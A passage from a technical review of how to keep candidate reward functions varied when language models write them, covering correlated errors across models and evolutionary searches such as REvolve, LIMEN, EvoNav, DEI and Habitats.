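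However, the models may not be so different, because developers draw on much of the same public text and code, tune their models towards similar preferences, and may train on text that other models wrote. If the two offsets in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the lead falls to about 1.1σ, and if they are identical it returns to 0.88σ.

A weak model also lowers the average quality of the batch. When Chang and colleagues ran Eureka on the object-turning task ShadowHand, it scored 7.90 with GPT-5.4 and 0.16 with the small model Qwen3-Coder-Flash. A designer who let the small model write half the batch would probably waste most of the training runs for that half. The loss is limited because only the best candidate counts. If eight of the 16 candidates were useless, the designer would still have the best of eight from the good model, and the expected lead over that model's average would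 fall from 0.88σ to 0.71σ. In this example, the gain from adding a good second model is about twice that loss.

### How alike different models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests that have many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. In their main analysis, 25 models each answered 100 requests 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, and an embedding model measured how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models once wrote the same motto word for word. The 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request came from about eight models on average. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models with similar training may not provide real diversity.

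Jiang and colleagues compare these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore compatible with quite different ideas. The count of eight models is also inconclusive, because it falls between the 1 expected if the models' answers were completely separate and the roughly 22 expected if the source made no difference.

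Some of the effect remained under this stricter test. Answers from the same model exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas did. Pooling is meant to fix this repetition within a model, but different models also often produced the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 models, 90.2% of the metaphors compared time to a river, and the next most common comparison appeared in only 4.5%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. If models converge on reward designs in a similar way, a pooled batch for a standard task would consist mostly of one design from many models.

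Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether models make the same mistakes by comparing the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, agreement was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for complete agreement, these results are 0.40 and 0.34.

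Choosing models from different companies would reduce this agreement only slightly. In the two collections, sharing a developer was associated with 2 and 7 percentage points more agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for both accuracy and confidence. Their measure, CAPA, is

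$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models give the same answer if each draws it at random from its own probabilities for the options. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models that are equally good but spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If the models give the right option average probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and every question has four options,

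$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{3}$$

At $p_1 = p_2 = 0.8$, chance agreement is 65.3%, so models that actually agree 80% of the time have a $\kappa_p$ of 0.42. Goel and colleagues found that $\kappa_p$ rises as models become more capable. This is a problem for pooling, because the strong models a designer would most want to combine are also the most likely to share mistakes. Neither study shows that shared training is the cause, since models that have little in common can still choose the same plausible wrong option.

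Correlated mistakes do less harm when someone can test every answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The 98.4% figure is the relevant one for a reward designer, who trains a policy on each candidate reward function and scores the policy. It somewhat overstates the benefit of using several models, because 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question include lucky guesses, and the best model did not get 15 attempts.

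### DEI: four models in one search

In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) compared several models with several copies of one model, using nearly the same number of model calls for each. The models write programs for Core War, a game in which short programs share a circular memory and try to crash one another. The search keeps an archive, a grid with room for one program per cell. A program's cell depends on the share of memory it touches and on its length multiplied by its average survival time. A new program enters if its cell is empty or if it is fitter than the program already there. In about nine out of ten calls, the language model edits a program from the archive, and in the rest it writes a new one.

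In the mixed version, four searches ran side by side, using GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. After each round, every search sent its best program to the others, which added it to their opponents and, if its cell was empty, to their archives. The same-model version worked the same way but used one model for all four searches. Each of the four searches made 62 calls per round, while a search running alone made 250. Donaghy and Rastogi then merged the four archives, keeping the best program in each cell. The QD-Score in the table is the total fitness of the programs in the archive.

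| Version | Cells filled | QD-Score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, four models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Dividing the work among four different models filled more cells than a single search, but dividing it among four copies of one model did not. The four-model version's QD-Score was 54% higher than the same-model version's. Part of that gain came from better programs, since the average fitness per filled cell was about 13% higher. However, according to the caption of the paper's QD-Score chart, the same-model version had the highest score at the end of the search, which contradicts the reported 54% gain.

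The exchanged programs give more direct evidence that the models tended to write different programs. In the same-model version, 9% to 35% of the programs that a search received belonged in a cell it had not yet filled, depending on the model. In the mixed version, 42% to 48% did.

The gain was less clear for the single best program, which is what a reward designer usually wants. Donaghy and Rastogi tested each search's best program against human-written programs that the searches had not used. The Sonnet search's best program beat or tied 85.0% of them in the mixed version and 82.5% in the version with four Sonnets, with standard deviations of about 9 and 11 points. For Haiku, the figures were 70.0% and 53.8%. Haiku may have improved because it received programs from a stronger model, rather than because that model was different.

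The published archive figures also do not separate the four same-model groups, so they do not show how close the best of those groups came to the mixed group. Fitness and survival depend on the opponents, which differed between versions, so the scores may not be on exactly the same scale. Most importantly, DEI evolved fighting programs, whose behaviour a simulator can measure directly, rather than reward functions, which may differ and still train the same policy.

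*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), another system that evolves programs, also picks the model for each edit from a pool. But it varies the temperature and filters out near-copies too, so its results cannot isolate the effect of pooling. For contest solutions, improving the prompt to one model added more variety than pooling 24 models. Jangra and Muresan link this to the models' shared preference for popular approaches.

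### Reward design: models swapped or used in turn

Many reward-design studies use more than one source model but don't pool the models' outputs. They usually repeat the whole search with a different model, as Chang and colleagues did with Eureka on ShadowHand. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* also tested three source models separately. These comparisons show which model leads to better rewards, but not whether a mixture would contain more distinct designs. The members of the "council" in LEARN-Opt, Cardenoso and Caarls's system, are programs that evaluate finished candidates, not source models.

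The nearest thing to pooling is a supplementary test of R²E in which Chang and colleagues changed the model from round to round. Qwen3.7-Max wrote the candidates in rounds one and four, DeepSeek V4 Pro in rounds two and five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in round three. The table gives the running score on Ant and the success rate on Pen, a task in which two hands open a pen cap:

| Source model | Ant | Pen |
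|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 7.56 | 0.968 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.64 | 0.947 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.99 | 0.977 |
| All three in turn | 7.75 | 0.954 |

The rotation did not beat the best single model on either task. It scored about the same as the average of its members' separate scores, weighted by each model's number of rounds, which is 7.68 on Ant and 0.961 on Pen. Success rates around 95% also leave little room for variety to help. Chang and colleagues suggest that changing models may interrupt a line of reasoning. However, their published prompts include earlier reward code and training results but not earlier reasoning, so a line of reasoning could carry over only through the code.

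This test provides little evidence about pooling, because one model wrote all 16 candidates in each round and they still shared that model's offset. Qwen wrote every candidate in the first round, when no good design had been found yet and variety probably matters most.

Chang and colleagues noticed that Qwen began with signals the environment already provided, DeepSeek with the behaviours the task seemed to need, and GPT with designs likely to make training fail. They infer from this that mixing models can make candidates less alike, but they did not measure how much the candidates differed in code, rewards or policies. No published reward-design study appears to have compared a batch drawn from several models with a batch of the same size from one model.

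### A comparison that would settle it

Such a study would need one task, one prompt that fully describes the interface, and several models (say four) whose rewards for that task are equally good on average. If their averages differed, a mixed batch could have a wide spread of scores simply because it combined strong and weak models. Each model would write 16 candidates without seeing any results, and the experimenter would train three policies on each candidate. A same-model batch would contain all 16 candidates from one model, and a mixed batch would contain four from each model. The experimenter could assemble many different mixed batches from the same 64 candidates without further training.

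EPIC distances would show which candidates differed only in scale, constants or shaping. The experimenter could then compare the trained policies with a cross-fitness matrix, but would have to score all of them under the same set of rewards because Behavioral Diversity depends on which rewards are in the set. Failed policies need separate treatment because they can differ from one another in useless ways. When Bolouri and colleagues count distinct behaviours, they include a policy only if it beats random actions on its own reward by more than half a standard deviation.

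Pooling would have added no behavioural variety if policies from different models were, on average, no further apart than policies from different candidates by the same model. Training policies on the same candidate with different seeds would show how much distance arises by chance. The experimenter could then retrain the winner of each batch with new seeds to test whether the extra variety had produced a better policy. Another batch, from one model given four different prompts, would show whether a designer could get the same benefit without other models.

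Training three policies on each of the 64 candidates would take 192 runs, not counting the retrained winners or the further batch with four prompts. On four RTX 4090 graphics cards, Chang and colleagues' full searches, with 80 candidates each, took 48 minutes for Ant and about 12 hours for AllegroHand. At those rates, the 192 runs would take about two hours for Ant and 29 hours for AllegroHand. Ant would take less time but might give misleading results, because the models may all have learned the same textbook reward for it.

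## Experiments with mutation, crossover and archives

Most reward-design systems write entirely new candidates only in the first round. After that, a language model edits or combines earlier candidates, so the variety of later batches depends on which ones the system keeps. Editing can produce designs that no first attempt contains, but a system that keeps only its best candidates soon fills with near-copies of one design. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this since 2024, but nearly all of their tests measured only scores. The exception is Habitats, which Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2026 and whose tests measured how differently the trained policies behave.

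### Designs that first attempts miss

In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested whether editing reward functions worked better than generating more first attempts, given the same number of training runs. They compared two rounds of Eureka, each with 16 candidates, against a single round of 32. The two rounds produced better policies on both of their collections of robot tasks.

Going from 16 to 32 first attempts raises the expected best score by only 0.30 standard deviations of the batch, according to the formula for the best of $K$. Sixteen edits can match that gain with a spread of only 0.17 batch standard deviations if they score as well as their parent on average. The second round also had training statistics from the first, so the result does not separate the effect of editing from the effect of feedback.

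Editing helps most when a good design can be built in steps. Suppose a task needs three reward components, and a first attempt includes each of them independently with a probability of 10%. Only one first attempt in a thousand has all three, so a batch of 80 has an 8% chance of containing such an attempt. Now suppose the designer runs five rounds of 16 instead. Each component raises the score by itself, and each edit keeps its parent's components and adds the next one with a probability of 10%. Even if no round adds more than one component, the chance of having all three by the end is about 95%. If the components help only when all three are present, the designer cannot tell from the scores that the first two are worth keeping, and most of the advantage disappears.

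Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison with a newer model. In their system, LIMEN, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a reward function together with an observation function, which determines what the agent can see. LIMEN edits earlier candidates one at a time, for 30 steps. For comparison, Jaswal and colleagues drew 30 candidates independently from the task prompt. The table gives success rates for two grid puzzles, a four-legged robot that has to recover from pushes (Go1) and a robot arm that follows a moving point (Panda):

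| Task | Average of 30 independent candidates | Best evolved candidate | The same candidate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium grid | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| Hard grid | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Go1 | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |
| Panda | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |

Comparing an average with a best is not quite fair, but the best independent candidate also fell far short of the evolved one on every task. Luck explains part of the gap. LIMEN selected its winners on three training runs each, and when Jaswal and colleagues retrained them with ten seeds, the two robot results fell. The grid results rose, but those agents also trained for longer. On the hard grid, the 76% in the table comes from the best of five searches. Another search reached 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

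Much of the gain on the grid tasks also came from better observations. When LIMEN could change only the reward, success was 19% on the medium grid and 1% on the hard one. On Panda, evolving the reward alone had a success rate of 70%, which was better than evolving both the reward and the observations.

An early version of the Go1 reward rewarded the robot for returning to its position only while it stood upright. A later edit removed that condition so that a tilting robot also got guidance, and success rose from 32% to 55%. The later version also had new observations, so the change to the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

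### How winners crowd out the rest

A population can lose diversity by chance alone. If 16 equally good candidates produce 16 offspring, each with one parent picked at random, on average only about ten of the candidates leave any offspring. After enough rounds, the whole population descends from one of the original 16. Selection speeds this up. Eureka goes from 16 lines of descent to one after a single round, unless the model starts over. Some of Eureka's later edits changed only coefficients.

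*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that kept more than one reward formula each round but still ended up with one kind of design. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert. A classifier estimates how much more often the expert takes an action in a given state than the agent does, and a formula turns the logarithm of that ratio into a reward. The search began with four known formulas. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini combined random pairs, and only the highest-scoring of the resulting formulas went on to the next round.

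After 200 candidates, the winning formula was

$$r(x) = 0.5 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\left[\tanh(x) + 1\right]$$

which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. A second, independent search on the same game produced formulas with "highly similar structures". Chirra and colleagues treat this as evidence that the search is stable. That may be right, because a formula with a single input leaves little room for variety and the S-shape may simply be best. Reward code for a robot has far more room. But a designer who wanted several different designs would have gained little from running this search twice.

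### Sub-populations in REvolve

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, object that Eureka is a greedy search because it discards everything but the latest winner. Their system spreads its candidates over 13 sub-populations, a technique known as the island model. Each generation works as follows:

1. REvolve picks a sub-population at random, favouring those with high average scores, and then picks parents in it, favouring those with high scores of their own.
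2. With a probability of one half, GPT-4 changes a single reward component of one parent. Otherwise it combines the best components of two parents from the same sub-population.
3. After 16 new candidates, REvolve trains a policy on each and scores it.
4. A new candidate joins its parents' sub-population if it scores at least as high as the average there.
5. From time to time, candidates migrate between sub-populations.

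The separation is meant to keep one strong design from taking over every sub-population at once. Comparing newcomers with the average score, not the maximum, lets in weaker candidates that may contain a new idea. In a sub-population with scores of 2, 4 and 9, a newcomer with a score of 6 gets in, whereas Eureka would drop it. Near-copies also get in, because the rule considers only the score and not how different a candidate is. If two copies of the best candidate join first, the average rises from 5 to 6.6, and the same newcomer is rejected.

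Thirteen sub-populations are also a lot for 16 starting candidates. If each candidate is equally likely to land in any of them, then on average three or four start empty and fewer than five have the two parents that crossover needs. The sub-populations can therefore have little effect until several generations have filled them, and a REvolve search lasts only seven generations.

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on driving, making a simulated humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand. People watched pairs of videos and chose the better behaviour, and an Elo system, as used in chess, turned their choices into scores. With the same number of candidates and human feedback for both, REvolve's final policies scored higher than Eureka's on all three tasks. On the usual Elo scale, the gaps mean people would prefer REvolve's policy 54% to 61% of the time. On driving, mutation and crossover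 together did better than crossover alone, which did better than mutation alone.

Each of these results comes from only two random seeds. None of the main experiments removed the sub-populations or the migration, so REvolve's lead could come from crossover, keeping good candidates for longer, or the sub-populations. Hazra and colleagues did not measure how varied the populations were.

### Crossover needs unlike parents

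Crossover can recombine only the components that its parents contain. R*, published by Li, Hao and colleagues in 2025, treats a reward function as a set of modules and exchanges whole modules between parents. The language model supplies mutations, and a separate step adjusts the parameters. Two parents with three reward components each can produce 63 different sets of components if they have none in common, but only seven if they have the same three. Prompts that ask a language model to combine two good rewards, such as the one for R²E's Evolver role, are limited in the same way, except that the model may add something new.

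High-scoring parents are often close relatives, because one is a recent edit of the other. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, built a remedy into the choice of parents. They extended REvolve to evolve learning rules, the code that updates a policy from experience, instead of reward functions. The search picks the first parent mainly by its score. It then gives every possible second parent $f_2$ the value

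$$S(f_2 \mid f_1) = \alpha F(f_2) + (1-\alpha)\,d(f_1,f_2)$$

and favours high values. $F$ is the score and $d$ is the edit distance between the two programs, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a near-copy of the first parent scores 0.6 and is at a distance of 0.05 from it, while an unrelated rule scores 0.4 and is at a distance of 0.7. At $\alpha = 1$ only the score counts, and the near-copy leads by 0.6 to 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the unrelated rule leads by 0.55 to 0.33.

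Sygkounas and colleagues compared three settings of $\alpha$ with GPT-5.2 as the source model. The best rule scored about 0.50 at $\alpha = 0$, about 0.56 at $\alpha = 1$, and 0.65 to 0.69 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The paper describes $\alpha = 0$ as the version without the distance term, but in its formula that version is $\alpha = 1$. The mixture beat both extremes, so the conclusion is the same under either reading. It rests on very few searches because each one takes ten generations of about 30 hours. The test also measured only the best score, not how varied the population remained.

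Edit distance might work less well for reward functions than for learning rules. Among the cart's four candidates, B is by far the furthest from A in characters, so this rule would tend to pair A with B, even though the two are equivalent when episodes never end. Learning rules are long programs, so a large edit distance between two of them is more likely to reflect a real difference.

### An archive sorted by the size of the code

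An archive can keep dissimilar candidates without making them compete with each other. LIMEN uses MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid. The grid's two axes are the number of values that the agent observes, in steps of about 50, and the number of nodes in the reward function's syntax tree.

LIMEN picks a parent from the whole archive 70% of the time, favouring high scores. The rest of the time, it picks one at random from one of several sub-populations. The prompt also includes the best programs so far, some programs from other cells, and recent failures with their error messages. A search with 30 candidates typically fills 15 to 20 cells, so the archive keeps at least half as many designs as the model wrote.

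Jaswal and colleagues call the two axes behavioural descriptors, but both measure code. All four of the cart's candidates have fewer than 30 nodes. If the cells for rewards also cover about 50 nodes, the four would share one cell, and the archive could not keep both the parking design and the shuttling one. Changing D's speed coefficient from 1 to 0.4 changes the behaviour of a perfect learner but not the number of nodes. Adding enough useless lines to a copy of A would move it to a new cell, where it would count as a different design.

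Sorting rewards by size may still help the search, perhaps by keeping a simple reward until the model finds a good use for it. Jaswal and colleagues argue that the archive prevents repeated refinement of a single design, but their published comparisons remove the whole evolutionary loop rather than the archive alone. An archive that sorted rewards by what the trained agents do, like the one DEI used for fighting programs, would guard against such repetition more directly.

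### Random restarts in EvoNav

Restarting a search brings in designs unrelated to the current best one. Ma and colleagues ran Eureka from scratch five times per task. *EvoNav*, a system for robots that navigate crowds, instead occasionally adds new candidates during the search, alongside mutation and crossover.

EvoNav can explore because its first stage trains no policies. A population of eight candidate reward functions evolves for ten generations on 1,000 recorded robot paths. Simple rules rank the paths, putting success above progress and progress above collision. Each candidate's score is the rank correlation between that order and the order given by its own rewards. In the second stage, the system trains small policies for 8,000 steps over 16 rounds of revision. The third stage has three rounds of full training, with ten million steps per policy.

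The first stage also tends to make candidates more alike. A reward function scores highest when it ranks the paths exactly as the rules do, so the scoring favors the same ranking in every candidate, including new ones from restarts, however different their code is. In the later stages, the language model revises each of the eight candidates separately, which at least prevents the descendants of one candidate from replacing the rest.

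With unpredictable pedestrians, EvoNav's policy reached its goal in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 86.7% for Eureka's and 89.4% for one trained on a hand-designed reward. The success rate was 90.1% with rewards from the first stage alone and 92.9% with those from the first two stages. These tests remove whole stages but never the restarts, so the restarts' contribution is unknown. The published results also include no measure of variety among the eight candidates.

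### Habitats: a population chosen by behaviour

Bolouri and colleagues designed Habitats to find many reward functions at once, without specifying a task. The prompts describe each environment as a playground and ask for simple, interesting aims. Each member of the population pairs a reward function with the policy trained on it.

#### The survival rule, the Planner and the Mutator

In each generation, Habitats trains a policy on every new reward and leaves older policies unchanged. It then scores every policy under every reward, which gives the cross-fitness matrix $F$. Member $i$ survives only if

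$$F[i,i] = \max_k F[k,i] \quad\text{and}\quad F[i,i] > F[\text{random},i]$$

That is, no other policy may do better on reward $i$ than the policy trained on it, and that policy must beat random actions.

This rule removes many duplicates that a code measure would miss. Suppose the policy trained on the cart's candidate A drives straight to the goal, and the policy trained on B waits one step first. Over 99 steps from four cells away, A's policy earns 483 under B and B's own policy earns 475, so the rule removes B. Only one of two equivalent rewards can survive unless there is a tie or the measurement is noisy. The rule can also remove a reward with a different aim if a policy trained on another reward happens to earn more under it.

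A language model called the Planner then receives the survivors, the matrix and two summary figures. The first is Behavioral Diversity, the average cosine distance between policies' profiles. The second is Specialist Quality, the average rescaled score of policies under their own rewards, which is 1 if every policy scores highest in the population under its own reward. The prompt includes a warning that a diversity below 0.3 means the population is becoming uniform. Its instructions are to make radical changes if quality is high and diversity is low, and simpler, more gradual ones if quality is low and diversity is high.

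The Planner decides how many new rewards to create. For each one, it picks zero to three parents and writes an instruction. A second prompt, the Mutator, turns the instruction into code, with up to four attempts to produce a function that runs.

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions. Direct mutation removes the Planner and gives the Mutator each survivor in turn, with a general request for a variation. In independent generation, the Mutator writes new rewards without seeing any parents. Both versions create one new reward per survivor. They also keep the survival rule and an instruction not to duplicate earlier rewards, so the experiment tests only the Planner and the use of parents.

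#### Diversity and quality in four environments

The environments were a card game without rules and three simulated bodies: Cart-Pole (a pole on a cart), Hopper (one leg) and Cheetah (a flat, two-legged runner). Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the reward functions. Searches ran for 15 generations in the card game and six in the other environments, with three random seeds each. The table gives the Behavioral Diversity of the final population and, in brackets, the average number of distinct profiles among policies that clearly beat random actions.

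| Environment | Independent generation | Direct mutation | Habitats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 0.38 (24) | 0.39 (23) | 0.67 (26) |
| Cart-Pole | 0.17 (1) | 0.29 (2) | 0.45 (2) |
| Hopper | 0.04 (1) | 0.04 (0) | 0.20 (3) |
| Cheetah | 0.03 (4) | 0.15 (4) | 0.22 (7) |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Habitats had the highest diversity in every environment. For comparison, a large population divided evenly between two unrelated kinds of behaviour would score about 0.5. Habitats has a weaker advantage in the numbers in brackets. In the card game, it found only slightly more distinct profiles than direct mutation, though they were further apart. In Hopper, it found an average of three distinct profiles, with a standard deviation of three.

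The final Specialist Quality averaged 0.85 for Habitats, 0.82 for direct mutation and 0.75 for independent generation. Over all generations, direct mutation scored highest, at 0.84 against 0.78 for Habitats. The extra diversity therefore did not obviously reduce quality, but this measure is only relative. In Hopper, direct mutation finished with a perfect 1.00 because each of its policies was the best of a poor group, and hardly any of them clearly beat random actions.

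Short training probably explains some of those failures, since the policies for the three simulated bodies trained for only 100,000 steps each. In a follow-up over ten generations, Bolouri and colleagues used 10 million steps for Cart-Pole and 50 million for the other two. Habitats still had the highest diversity throughout the added generations.

The comparison favors Habitats because its Planner receives the diversity figure and instructions to raise it when it is low, while the other two versions have neither. A higher figure shows that a language model can use such feedback to steer a population, but a higher score on a measure the Planner had never received would be stronger evidence of diversity.

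The three versions also differ in total training. Every policy trains for the same number of steps, but the Planner sets the number of new rewards, while the other versions follow a fixed rule. The diversity figures are also not on a common scale, because each version scores its policies only under its own rewards.

#### Reuse on ten new tasks

A test of reuse avoids some of these problems. Bolouri and colleagues chose ten card tasks before the evolution began, such as playing cards in ascending order or building a pattern in which the outer two cards match. From each version's final survivors they drew 15 policies at random and froze them. A new policy then learned which of the 15 to use at each step. They compared its results with those of a policy trained from scratch on the same task for 20,000 episodes. The table shows the share of tasks on which the reused policies did better, with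 a tie counting as half:

| Episodes of new training | Independent generation | Direct mutation | Habitats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 5,000 | 36.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| 10,000 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Habitats led from 10,000 episodes on, but not at 5,000. Its final lead over direct mutation was half a task out of ten. Many tasks were too easy to separate the methods. On five, both the Habitats library and the policy trained from scratch scored exactly 10 in every run. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to evolve the library, in which every policy had already trained for 20,000 episodes. That computation is worthwhile only if a designer expects many new tasks.

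#### A contraction and a recovery

In one card search, a single policy displaced four specialists. It had learned from a reward called "The Composite Arithmetic Solver", which combined products with evenly spaced numbers. The specialists' rewards were for cards in ascending order, evenly spaced cards, consecutive cards and a pair in which one number divides the other. One policy could satisfy several of these at once, since a row of 2, 3 and 4 is ascending, evenly spaced and consecutive. The survival rule removed all four rewards, although a person would call them different aims.

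Later generations added rewards for patterns of prime, even and divisible numbers, and the range of behaviour widened again. Bolouri and colleagues attribute the recovery partly to the Planner. This is plausible but untested, because nobody reran the first search from the point of contraction without the Planner, and direct mutation might also have restored the range. A second search went through a milder takeover, and a third had none.

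#### Three Gemini models

Bolouri and colleagues also ran Habitats on the card game for 30 generations with each of three models:

| Source model | Final Behavioral Diversity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.80 | 0.06 |

Specialist Quality was almost 1 for all three. Argon, the strongest model, produced by far the most diversity, but Gemini 3.8 Flash produced less than the older 3.5 Flash, so a newer model does not always help. In the test of longer searches, Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached 0.61 on the same game after the same number of generations. The gap between its two results gives a rough idea of how much results vary between sets of searches, and Argon's lead is larger than that gap. Each model served as both Planner and Mutator, so the test does not show which job benefits from a stronger model.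 Argon was also not tested with direct mutation, which might have become more diverse as well.

#### Varied aims and varied means

Habitats almost certainly finds new behaviours as well as new code. One Cheetah policy gallops backwards, another crawls on its belly, and a third jumps on the spot. A Cart-Pole policy keeps the pole hanging straight down while the cart rolls at a steady speed, which would count as failure in a normal balancing task.

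A designer with one fixed task could use hardly any of these. If the Cheetah has to run forwards, a reward for galloping backwards greatly increases Behavioral Diversity without making success more likely. The designer needs different ways to achieve the same aim. Some of Habitats' results are of this kind. For example, two Hopper policies both move forwards, one in long leaps and the other in controlled strides with slow joints. The diversity figure does not distinguish this kind of variety from a change of aim, so it cannot show how much of Habitats' advantage would remain on a fixed task.

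### More behaviours or only higher scores

Apart from Habitats, the reward-design experiments here show that a method led to higher scores, which can happen without the search producing more kinds of behaviour. A second round of Eureka gains from feedback, and REvolve gains from having more good candidates to build on, but either gain could come from repeatedly improving a single design. The tests of crossover in REvolve and of parent choice in the search for learning rules are more relevant to diversity, because they change how the search combines candidates. They suggest that combining dissimilar parents helps, but the only evidence is the final score.

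Habitats and DEI did measure behaviour, and both found that it became more varied. But neither designed rewards for a fixed task, because Habitats has no task and DEI evolved the fighting programs themselves. They therefore leave open whether sub-populations, archives or restarts keep a batch of rewards varied in its effects.

Existing tools are enough to test whether REvolve's sub-populations increase behavioural variety. An experimenter could run REvolve on one task with 13 sub-populations and again with one, using the same number of candidates. The final policies from both runs that reach a minimum task score would then be scored under the same rewards in one cross-fitness matrix. If the 13 sub-populations produced a better best policy but no more distinct profiles, they would be improving the search for some reason other than behavioural variety.
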